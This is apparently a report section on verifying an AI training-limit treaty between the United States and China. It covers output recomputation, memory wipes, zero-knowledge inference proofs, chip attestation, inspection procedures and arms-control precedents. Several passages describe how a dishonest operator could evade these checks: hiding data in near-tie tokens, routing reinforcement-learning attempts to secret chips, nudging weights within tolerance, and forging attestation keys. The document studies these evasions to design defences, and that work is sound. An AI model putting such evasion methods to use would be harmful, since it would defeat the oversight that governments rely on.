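Rounding lets a dishonest operator hide a small amount of data in each answer. In a 1,000-token answer, there are perhaps 20 places where two tokens score so closely that an honest run could produce either. By choosing between them, the operator could hide about 20 bits, enough for two or three letters.

An operator could hide far more if inspectors let some answers go completely unexplained. According to the forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes would let an operator generate about 1% of its output with an undeclared model without arousing suspicion. The post describes how an operator with 5% of its chips in a secret data centre and the rest under inspection could exploit this. The inspected chips would generate attempts for reinforcement learning and send out the best ones in the unexplained 1%,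 and the secret chips would train on them. The secret chips could only process a small share of the attempts anyway, so losing the other 99% would not slow the training much.

The post assumes that each rack can send 100 kilobytes a second. One percent of that could carry roughly 20 million tokens a day. Its author would want to reduce the unexplained share below 0.01%, or about 200,000 tokens per rack per day. He or she thinks that discarding so many attempts would make training with current methods impractical.

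Part of the solution is to make honest repeats match more closely. Karvonen and colleagues note that some existing software gives identical results on the same type of chip, however many requests the server is handling. Inspectors could then require an exact match. An operator with many kinds of chips and its own software would lose some flexibility, but a treaty could reasonably require that.

For training, the tolerance applies to the weights. Suppose inspectors accept a difference of ε between the recomputed and saved weights after each segment. Over 10,000 segments, random errors would partly cancel and total about 100ε, but an operator who always pushed the weights in the same direction could move them by 10,000ε. Whether that could teach the model anything useful depends on how small ε is. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* addresses this problem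 by controlling the differences between chips when an auditor repeats the training.

Even if all declared work matches its recomputation, some chip-hours may remain unexplained. Under the forum post's proposal, declared work should account for more than 95% of a site's computation, but an honest site might not reach that figure at night. Inspectors could fill the idle time with assigned calculations that a chip can finish on schedule only if it is doing nothing else. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) investigates such tests for cases where inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it.

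### Wiping the memory

A secret model has to be stored somewhere. If inspectors can show that a server's memory contains only the declared model, the server can't be running another one beside it. A memory-wipe check has five steps:

1. The inspectors send the server a seed, and the server fills its memory with random-looking data that it calculates from the seed. Calculating the data has to be fairly slow.
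2. The inspectors ask for the contents of randomly chosen places in memory. The server has to answer quickly, so it can't calculate the data only after hearing the question.
3. The inspectors calculate the same data from the seed and compare.
4. The server reloads the approved model through a fast connection that accepts nothing else.
5. Normal service resumes, and recomputation checks that the answers come from the approved model.

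The check has to cover nearly all the memory. In the forum post's example, a rack has 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so a small one-gigabyte model would take up only 0.005% of the total. By the sampling formula, inspectors would need to test about 60,000 places to have a 95% chance of finding it. A computer can easily read that many places, but it is harder for inspectors to be sure they know about all the memory, because chips also have areas that only their built-in software can use. The post's author therefore called memory wipes "maybe impractical", but later added that the rest of the toolkit, particularly recomputation and continuous memory tests, was probably workable.

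A wipe also can't rule out a model being loaded afterward, so inspectors have to repeat it before the operator has time to bring in another one. At 100 kilobytes a second, sending in a secret three-gigabyte model would take more than eight hours, and larger models would take proportionally longer. An hourly wipe would prevent this, but an operator might split its model into many small parts that work separately, so the recommended interval is a few minutes. Reloading a 700-gigabyte model at 100 gigabytes a second takes seven seconds. Doing this every five minutes would take up a little over 2% of the server's time, in addition to the time for filling and testing the memory. The server would also lose its stored data on unfinished conversations and have to process them again.

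### Two pilots and no published results

Amodo's pilot combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its description of the pilot gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, so the pilot is not yet evidence that the combination works. Amodo is also working on tap design, network traffic fingerprinting and memory wipes.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, and a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which should make the findings more convincing than a company's own tests. Both projects are very small compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips, but they could answer some basic questions, such as how often the system wrongly flags an honest operator.

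Cankaya considers false alarms a political problem as well as a technical one. A mismatch could come from a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, a mistake in the inspectors' software or an attempt to cheat. If the two sides treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they get used to dismissing mismatches, a cheater can blame a malfunction. A pilot that measures ordinary faults would help both sides tell these causes apart.

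### Anthropic's FlashProve

Recomputation requires the operator to put its secret weights in a room it shares with its rival. The operator can keep the weights on its own chips if it instead uses a zero-knowledge proof, a file that confirms the result of a calculation without revealing the secret numbers behind it.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. With FlashProve, a provider publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights and then attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can use the proof to check that the answer came from that model.

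Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The figures come from Anthropic, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
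|---|---|
| Speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparation | 39 minutes, then good for about 16 million requests |
| Extra chip time | 72 times ordinary processing on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast. FlashProve's closest competitor is Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026 and reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model. Attestable handles much longer texts, up to 16,000 tokens, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company calls its results preliminary, and it has not released its code.

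Proving every answer on a busy service would be impractical at an overhead of 70 to 95 times, but inspectors need only a sample. If a site gives a million answers a day and 1% of them come from an undeclared model, 300 proofs have a 95% chance of exposing that model. One H100 could produce these proofs in about 47 minutes if each covered 1,024 tokens. As with other samples, the operator would first have to submit fingerprints of all its answers.

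A more serious problem is that FlashProve proves the answers of a slightly different model. It uses whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions makes no difference, while most services use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding makes the order matter. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary answers with the whole-number version of the model, and none matched that version's first choice at every token. Anthropic also offers a test that accepts some differences, but this gives a dishonest operator the same kind of freedom as a tolerance in recomputation. To get the full guarantee, a company would have to serve its customers the whole-number version, without choosing tokens at random.

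The prototype also can't handle more than 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a long conversation or a day's work by an AI agent would use. It works only for models that, like Maverick, use a fraction of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's design, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. The team used Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics, to prove that the method is secure. It did not prove that the faster program people would normally use to check FlashProve's proofs follows the method exactly. Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype and has not announced plans to use it with Claude.

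### Proving a training run

Proofs of training are much further behind. According to *Optimistic verifiable training*, by 2024 researchers had produced practical proofs only for very simple training, such as fitting a line to data. Later systems can prove small adjustments to existing models, but by late 2026 nobody was publicly known to have proved a training run anywhere near the frontier.

There is therefore no reliable figure for how much compute the proofs would take. If training had the same overhead as FlashProve, proofs for 300 of the 10,000 segments in the example would take two to three times as much compute as the whole run. Shorter segments would reduce this, because the number of proofs needed depends on the share of segments that are false, not on their length. If the developer took a fingerprint after every step of a million-step run, proofs for 300 steps would take 2% to 3%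 of the run's compute. But this assumes that developers could train a good model in arithmetic that suits the proofs, which is harder than converting a finished model. For the next few years, recomputation is the more realistic way to check training.

### Trusting the chip's own signature

Checking work with secure hardware takes much less computation. A protected part of the chip can sign a fingerprint of the program and model it has loaded, using the same kind of secret key that could confirm the chip's location. Recent Nvidia chips can already do this, which is called attestation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the technology works today, on a limited scale, for calculations that are not very sensitive. For the most sensitive ones, it thinks governments would first need to invest seriously in data-centre security.

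Researchers have broken such protections several times. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted secret signing keys from Intel processors with software alone, and Intel had to issue updates. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and elsewhere presented TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to spy on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys and showed that an attacker could use them to make Nvidia chips appear protected when they were not. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks.

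That reply may satisfy a company that rents servers from a reputable provider, but under a treaty the operator owns the building and has years to tamper with the chips. Shavit therefore combined attestation with random examinations of the chips, because he expected most physical attacks to leave damage an inspector could find. Cankaya objects to relying on attestation even if the chips are undamaged, because the manufacturer might have cooperated with its own government. China and the United States would each have to trust signatures from chips designed by the other country's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei.

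### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it shows | What happens to the secrets | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running training segments | The declared code and data produced the saved weights | Weights and data enter a trusted cluster | 3% of the run in the example, plus storage | Nobody can forge a convincing transcript |
| Re-running answers | The declared model wrote them | Weights and customers' text enter a trusted cluster | Less than writing the sampled answers again, plus taps | The taps see all the traffic |
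| Memory wipes | No room for an undeclared model at that moment | They stay on the operator's server | A few percent of the server's time | Inspectors know about all the memory |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The model with the published fingerprint wrote the answer | Weights stay with the operator; its design does not stay secret | 70 to 95 times ordinary processing for each proved answer | The operator serves a whole-number version |
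| Attestation | The chip reports that it loaded the declared program | They stay on the operator's chip | Very little | Nobody has extracted the key, and the manufacturer is honest |

For a data centre that only does inference, the strongest combination is taps, recomputation of a sample, and frequent memory wipes. Each counters a different way of cheating. For example, recomputation catches false answers, and wipes make it hard to keep a second model on the same chips. For a large declared training run, recomputing segments of the run, as Shavit proposes, is still the best option, although forged transcripts remain an unsolved problem. Attestation adds so little overhead that it can be used with either approach, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

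Of these methods, only zero-knowledge proofs would let the United States check a Chinese model without trusting any Chinese chip and without the model leaving China's control. They would become more attractive if FlashProve's successors could handle longer texts and ordinary arithmetic. Until then, both governments would need a cluster that they trust to repeat the work correctly and keep its details secret, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

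## Making inspections and equipment that both sides can trust

Every way of checking a declared data centre puts a rival's people or instruments near the machines that hold a company's most valuable secrets. The inspected side fears that a power meter contains a hidden transmitter, or that an inspector is learning how to sabotage the site, while the inspecting side fears that the operator has rigged the meter to show normal power use. Measures that reassure one side can alarm the other. For example, if Chinese engineers build the meters for Chinese sites, Beijing need not worry about hidden transmitters, but Washington has little reason to believe the readings.

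### A visit from notice to report

The United States and China have no procedure for inspecting each other's data centres, but they can take most of the steps for one from arms control. Suppose American inspectors visit a Chinese site where China has declared 100,000 chips, and Chinese inspectors can visit American sites on the same terms.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Two days before | Washington announces a visit but does not name the site. Beijing has already approved everyone on the list of inspectors. |
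| Arrival | Ten inspectors land in China, and Chinese technicians examine their tools. |
| Four hours later | The inspectors name the site. The operator stops all movements of hardware and sends digital fingerprints of its records. |
| Day 2 | The inspectors reach the site. Escorts explain which areas are closed and why. |
| Days 2 to 5 | The inspectors count a sample of chips, check seals and cameras, replace faulty meters and choose work for recomputation. |
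| Day 6 | Both sides sign a report that includes their disagreements. |

Russian and American inspectors worked in a similar way under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They gave at least 32 hours' notice and named the base only after landing. Surprise is less useful at a data centre because an operator can stop a forbidden training run in seconds. But it can't quietly remove thousands of chips in a day, so inspectors would mainly check the hardware and the equipment that monitors the site for the rest of the year. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to spend a lot of time at a site at first, then return at random times, when the operator changes its hardware, or when the other government demands a visit.

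The inspection team needs people who can open a server, examine a seal and read Chinese. Escorts stay with the inspectors throughout, as they do in nuclear arms control. Inspectors may see serial numbers, cables and their own equipment, but the operator covers screens and customers' names. If the inspectors want a photograph, an escort takes it with an agreed camera and each side keeps a copy.

When the inspectors leave, their meters, network recorders, seals and cameras stay behind. Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides monitor the doors and fences together, while the inspectors' own cameras watch the chips. Harack and colleagues also suggest microphones, infrared cameras and vibration sensors, which can reveal tampering without showing what the chips are computing.

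The inspectors want a sample that the operator can't predict, and the operator doesn't want them to single out a particular customer's servers. The two sides can therefore draw the sample together. Each secretly picks a number from 1 to 100,000, attaches a long string of random characters, and gives the other a fingerprint of the result. Without the extra characters, a computer could find the number by trying all 100,000. Then both reveal their numbers and add them up, subtracting 100,000 if the total is higher. The fingerprints prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so neither controls the total. A program that both have examined uses the total to generate a list of 3,000 serial numbers.

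Some disagreements will outlast the visit. The report should record what the inspectors asked for, what the operator did and how each side explains it, without deciding who is right. An entry might read:

> Inspectors asked to open server 5 in rack 212 (item 7). The operator refused because a hospital was using it, and offered to move the hospital's work first. Inspectors sealed the server at 11:20 and opened it at 16:05. The seal was intact. One of eight serial numbers did not match the registry. The operator says it replaced a failed chip in March and will produce the old one within ten days. Inspectors have not confirmed this.

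The seal makes the refusal much less serious, because the operator could not easily have swapped the chip during those five hours.

### Instruments that answer only yes or no

An information barrier gives inspectors a result without revealing the secret measurements behind it. Nuclear scientists developed the idea for inspecting warheads, whose radiation reveals details of their design. British and Norwegian scientists, who began working together in 2007, built a detector that analysed the radiation internally and showed only a green or red light.

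Power readings create a similar problem. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that a thousand readings a second from one chip can leak data, even with the chip's security features switched on. Combined readings from many chips are much safer. A barrier could compare the fast readings with the declared work and report only "match" or "mismatch".

Each such answer carries one bit of information, so ten thousand answers would give inspectors 10,000 bits. At one byte per weight, the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek V3 take up about five trillion bits. Inspectors could not steal the model this way, but a single well-chosen question could reveal whether an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of network. Both sides therefore have to approve the types of question in advance. The operator could examine the testing software, while the inspectors kept some of the test questions secret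 so that the operator couldn't prepare for them.

The barrier also hides evidence that inspectors may need. They cannot tell from a red light whether the cause is a secret training run or a loose cable, so the two sides should agree beforehand how much more inspectors may see when the light is red.

### Building extra copies and taking some apart

One way to check a rival's equipment is to ask for more of it than necessary and dismantle some at random. If the Americans deliver two identical meters, the Chinese can pick one to take apart and install the other. If both meters contain a transmitter, the Chinese should find one. If only one does, they have an even chance of dismantling that meter and causing a scandal for the Americans; otherwise, they will install it. American and Soviet negotiators wrote a similar rule for the equipment that measured each other's underground explosions.

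A site with 100,000 chips needs about 1,400 rack meters. Suppose the Americans deliver 1,700 and the Chinese dismantle 300. If 1% of the meters are rigged, the Chinese have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if only one meter is rigged, they would miss it 82% of the time, and one may be enough for a spy. The operator should therefore also control how the meters communicate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping them off the internet, so that they can't easily send secrets out or receive a command to sabotage many servers at once.

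The inspectors, in turn, worry that the operator could tamper with the installed meters, which will be in its building for years. They can put the meters in cases that show signs of being opened, then remove a few meters at random on each visit and check them for changes. The operator may object that a removed meter still holds sensitive readings, so the two sides should examine it together at the site and destroy its memory there.

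Dismantling works best if the device is simple. Harack and colleagues note that engineers can reliably image older, single-layer chips, but have no known way to map the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it. Nor can they prove that two such chips are identical, so inspectors learn little about one chip by taking apart another. A power meter doesn't need a leading chip. Engineers from both countries could design the meter together, have an older factory make its parts while both sides watched, and publish the plans with a reward for anyone who found a flaw.

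If the two sides still didn't trust one shared design for a network recorder, they could run an American, a Chinese and a third-country version on the same cable. All three should produce the same fingerprints, and any mismatch would need an explanation.

### A shared facility on neutral ground

Recomputation needs a cluster that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose putting it in a neutral country, in a data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard.

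*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how the two sides could divide the work at such a site. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, since it needs to trust the answers. The inspected side controls the surrounding room, where it can prevent leaks by blocking radio signals, searching people for storage devices as they leave and watching what appears on the screens.

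In a stricter version, the operator's hardware would lock a newly trained model with one key from each side. Neither side could read the model until it reached the shared facility, and the operator could use it only after the inspectors released their key. This would give the operator a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also let inspectors withhold a very expensive model over a minor dispute, which neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek would readily accept.

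A neutral site makes it harder for either government to seize the computers, but the model weights still have to leave the inspected country, which could require a licence under China's proposed export rules. A jointly guarded room in the inspected country would avoid the export, though the host's police could reach the computers more easily. The two sides could try out either arrangement with open-weight models first.

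### What earlier inspections took to arrange

The closest model for testing equipment is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo also recommends as an inspiration. American and Soviet officials disagreed about how to measure the size of an underground nuclear explosion. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushed it. The Soviets preferred seismographs, which could be placed much farther from the explosion. Each side sent a delegation to the other's test site in January, and they agreed on detailed rules in May. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan in September. The new protocol to the test treaty followed in 1990.

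An AI version could use one rack of chips in each country, both training the same open-weight model. Each side would bring its sensors to the other's rack, and the host would then try to find out what secrets those sensors could have collected. No company would have to show its own models, and neither government would have to accept a limit on training beforehand.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles introduced permanent inspection. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Americans used an X-ray machine that scanned only part of each missile container, which was enough to rule out a banned missile. But in March 1990 the factory shipped several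 missiles unscanned because the two sides had not agreed on how the machine should work, and they needed weeks to resolve the dispute.

The START treaties on long-range weapons allowed inspectors to visit bases and count warheads, which could be covered to hide their shape. START I, signed in 1991, also required the sides to share almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights and, according to Scher and colleagues, any playback equipment needed to read it. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, since inspectors could do little with a server log in a private format.

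The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best-developed rules for protecting secrets. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection almost anywhere, though no country has ever done so. Under "managed access", the host may cover equipment, remove documents, limit chemical tests to banned substances and let inspectors enter only some rooms, which they pick at random. The host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before letting them inside, while they watch the exits. Negotiating the convention took more than a decade, and Britain and others held practice inspections at their own sites before accepting the rules.

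Nuclear safeguards show how routine inspections can grow. The International Atomic Energy Agency now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, using material records, seals, cameras and samples. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency had existed for thirteen years before its members settled on a standard inspection agreement. The agency's original methods focused on declared material and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. That failure led to wider access rights in the 1990s.

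Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined inspection rules in 33 treaties and found that agreements between two countries used the countries' own inspectors 95% of the time. They recommend a new international body for AI, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. Two countries don't have that problem, though a neutral team might help when they disagree about what an inspector saw.

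### Where AI is different

Chemical weapons inspectors can look for sarin, which has almost no peaceful use. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an inspector learns very little from finding AI chips, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Managed access, which lets a host protect secrets during an inspection, also works badly in data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to log off its computers, but in a data centre the computers are what the inspectors need to check.

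Weapons also change more slowly than AI. The chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities can change substantially in 6 to 24 months. A list of permitted software could be out of date before both governments approved it. Hidden transmitters are much smaller than they were during the Votkinsk inspections, and a small drone could carry one into a building.

Experienced inspectors may be hard to keep. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at AI companies. Most inspectors would not need a senior engineer's experience to count chips or check seals, but a few would have to understand a training run well enough to notice a forged one.

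### China and the United States as hosts

China has accepted a good deal of foreign inspection. International inspectors have made hundreds of visits to its chemical facilities since 1997, and some of its civilian nuclear sites are open to safeguards. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories also worked together in the 1990s, and in 1998 they held a demonstration in Beijing of equipment for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. Their collaboration ended soon afterwards, amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets.

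The best recent example of China admitting American inspectors is in company auditing. China had refused for years to let them examine the work of auditors there, citing state secrets. Congress then threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. In 2022 more than thirty inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing audit files, and their agency reported complete access for the first time. Checks on how Chinese companies use American exports improved in a similar way after Washington announced penalties for blocked visits in October 2022. The following August, it removed 27 Chinese organisations from a warning list after completing its checks.

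Access was much worse when the subject embarrassed the government. World Health Organization scientists who went to Wuhan in 2021 did not get the raw patient data they had asked for. In negotiations on the 1996 nuclear test ban, China opposed letting countries use their own intelligence to trigger inspections, because this favoured countries with better satellites. It also wanted to require a large majority to approve an inspection, and the final text requires 30 of the 51 council members.

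As far as is publicly known, Beijing has not said whether it would admit foreign inspectors to AI data centres. Its 2023 initiative on AI governance stresses national sovereignty, and its record suggests it would want equal inspection rights and inspections limited to narrow questions. The Chinese scholars who wrote with Shih and colleagues support work on verification methods that both countries trust, but they don't speak for the government.

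The United States can also be reluctant to accept inspections. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate required that samples collected in the country not be sent abroad for analysis. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to lose.

### Building checks into chips or adding them later

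A chip that reported on its own work could give inspectors the most detailed evidence, because it has direct access to the code and data. Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would put a secure processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor would monitor what goes in and out of the chip, and could block work that breaks agreed rules. The designers want several parties to approve any change to the rules, so that one government can't use the system against another.

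China has already objected to much simpler functions. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. In July 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let sales resume, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

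Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips, so the complaint may not have been only about security. But Nvidia could not have settled the matter by handing over a chip, because examining a chip's whole structure leaves it unusable. Any scheme in which American chips report to American inspectors could raise the same objection. If the chips could also be switched off remotely, as the flexible guarantees could allow, that would look to Beijing like the function it had complained about.

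Each combination of chip and country leaves someone with a reason for suspicion:

| Chips | What Beijing may fear | What Washington may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | Hidden American functions | Tampering by the owner |
| Huawei chips in China | Inspectors learning the design | False reports that the maker built in |
| Nvidia chips in the United States | False reports that the maker built in | Inspectors learning the design |

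*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives other reasons to doubt existing security features. Intel counted 55 flaws in such features in its own and AMD's chips in 2024. Many flaws in finished hardware can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Current versions also don't work well with the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

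Devices added outside the chip avoid much of this. They can work with chips from either country, and engineers can make them simple enough to inspect. But they have to infer what a chip is doing from outside. Network recorders can't read encrypted traffic without the key, and tapping every connection between chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of a server. The most precise monitoring may also need a device for every chip.

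Recomputation is also harder when the original work ran on a rival's chips. If American inspectors re-run work from a Huawei chip on another Huawei chip, a hidden function in the chip could falsify the result. They could have the developer convert its program to run on American chips, but rounding differences would then be larger. Imitating the Huawei chip in software would be more exact, but one specialist estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation, which makes it impractical for all but tiny samples.

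Added devices are the better place to start, because the two governments can test and replace them without replacing the chips. Built-in checks would be a useful second source of evidence, especially if they could report on a chip but not disable it.

### Who is building and attacking the equipment

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on two servers with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The company adds equipment to check where the chips are, what work they are doing and which model they have loaded. A separate processor starts before the server does, checks the server's built-in software and signs its power readings. Another computer compares this evidence with a signed description of the job, without keeping the network traffic.

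The institute's red team will try to defeat the system by replacing the built-in software, forging signatures, falsifying power readings, sending data by hidden routes and physically tampering with the machines. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. The project will run for 18 months and had no published results by early December 2026.

One target is to estimate an H100's computation from its power use with an error of no more than 10%. That error is reasonable for 16 chips, but at a site with 100,000, an operator who could exploit the whole margin could hide the work of 10,000. Those chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in nine and a half months. Lucid Computing itself says the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it up.

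Lucid Labs offers researchers space in a California data centre through its *Lab Access Program*. The space is free for those who promise to publish, but so far the program has one cabinet and does not guarantee any AI chips. According to Lucid, a review by Amodo found good progress on the mathematics of recomputation, but not on securing the machines that would do it, installing network taps or carrying out physical audits. It also found that test attacks on complete recomputation systems had not started.

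More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these problems in San Francisco on 17 May 2026, at a workshop run by two American non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The workshop report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes work on detecting tampering from a chip's physical properties, proving mathematically that software is free of certain kinds of flaws, and designing open hardware that outsiders can examine. Many of the methods were not ready for large-scale use. The organisers' page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, lists eleven speakers, none from a Chinese institution.

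Much less is publicly known about Chinese work. Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced chips with confidential computing, which includes attestation. That technology could help inspectors, but Huawei did not develop it for a treaty. No Chinese equivalent of Lucid's test site is publicly known. If Western engineers finish the equipment before Chinese engineers join them, Beijing will have to judge a rival's completed design, which joint development is supposed to prevent.

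### Time and cost

| Task | Published estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Joint monitoring of data-centre doors and fences | Less than 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Designing and installing devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of concentrated work | Harack and colleagues |
| Testing one design on 16 chips | 18 months | Lucid Computing |
| Getting new built-in checks into a meaningful share of AI chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
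| Replacing 4 million insecure chips | $120 billion | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |

The estimate of several months looks optimistic next to Lucid's schedule, which allows 18 months for a system that will cover only two servers. The shorter estimate probably depends on governments treating the work as urgent and accepting a device with known weaknesses. Production would also take time, because one meter per rack for the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would mean about 280,000 meters, not counting any extras to be dismantled.

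Inspectors would be cheap by comparison. Shavit's method would need perhaps 470 of them for today's stock of chips. They would cost $38 million to $61 million a year at the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors, or $235 million to $1.4 billion if all of them were paid like senior AI engineers.

Visits could begin before the new equipment is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the MIRI draft would require the operator to switch those chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than verifying a claim about training, but shutting down a site with 100,000 H100s would leave about $3 billion worth of chips unused.

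## Reaching an agreement and responding to a failed check

Even if two governments could check each other's AI training, they would still have to want an agreement and know what to do when a check fails. The two problems are connected, because a government deciding whether to sign will consider how much the other side could cheat without consequences.

### When restraint pays better than racing

Suppose the United States and China can each either keep to a limit on training or race. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with the American score first.

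| | China keeps the limit | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the limit | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| United States races | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without checks, a country that races gets a payoff of 8 instead of 6 if its rival keeps the limit, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival races, so both race and each get 3.

Now suppose that each side has a probability p of catching a secret run as soon as it starts. The rival of a country that is caught goes back to racing, so the cheat gets 3. On average, cheating is then worth:

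**8 − 5p**

This is less than 6 if p is above 40%, so even fairly weak monitoring would make cheating a bad bet.

Late discovery is worse, because the cheat keeps part of its advantage. If it has already gained a share s of the advantage, p has to be above 0.4 ÷ (1 − s). For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, which takes 29 days, and an advantage that grows evenly over that time, the results are:

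| Discovery | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| At the start | 40% |
| Day 6 | 50% |
| Day 15 | 83% |
| Day 18 or later | Even certain detection is not enough |

The required chance of detection also depends on what each government expects from a race. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib wrote that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance, while second place could mean annihilation in a war. If successful cheating is worth 100 instead of 8, the chance of immediate detection has to be at least 97%. If both sides believe that a race would probably end with a model nobody controls, and score the race at −10, a chance of 11% is enough.

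If there is a 30% chance that a false alarm will wreck the agreement, keeping the limit is worth only 5.1, and the required chance of detection rises from 40% to 58%.

### Whether Beijing would see a limit as a trap

Some evidence supports Jake Sullivan's view that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as traps. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow took to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Chinese experts quoted by the Global Times went further, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). They said the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China.

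Other Chinese figures want more cooperation. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should expand their dialogue on AI because of "a growing need" for cooperation. Zeng Yi's call for shared red lines and Dong's call for proof instead of promises also support cooperation. None of the three speaks for the government, but their views suggest that Beijing might accept rules it had helped to write and could verify for itself.

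The best answer to the suspicion of a trap is that a common limit restricts the leader more. If both countries agreed to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP, the country already training larger models would have to give them up, while the other could keep growing until it reached the limit. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their draft treaty. But this answer fails if Washington keeps cutting off China's supply of chips after the agreement, because China would then have promised not to overtake the United States but gained no easier way to catch up.

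### Whether the relationship can bear more

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. This fits the payoff table, since a country that expects to win soon has little reason to accept a draw.

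The relationship could change quickly, though. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that mass unemployment or AI-assisted weapons could suddenly create the political will for a slowdown. They work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns on these risks. McGuire is probably right about 2026, but his view is a poor reason to delay the preparations. He himself thinks dialogue can build confidence, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

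Some Americans doubt that the United States needs a deal. The newsletter post *America First* points out that coordination is necessary only if China might otherwise overtake the United States, and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. It could, but only until its lead of a few months ran out.

### Whether a deal would reward the less honest side

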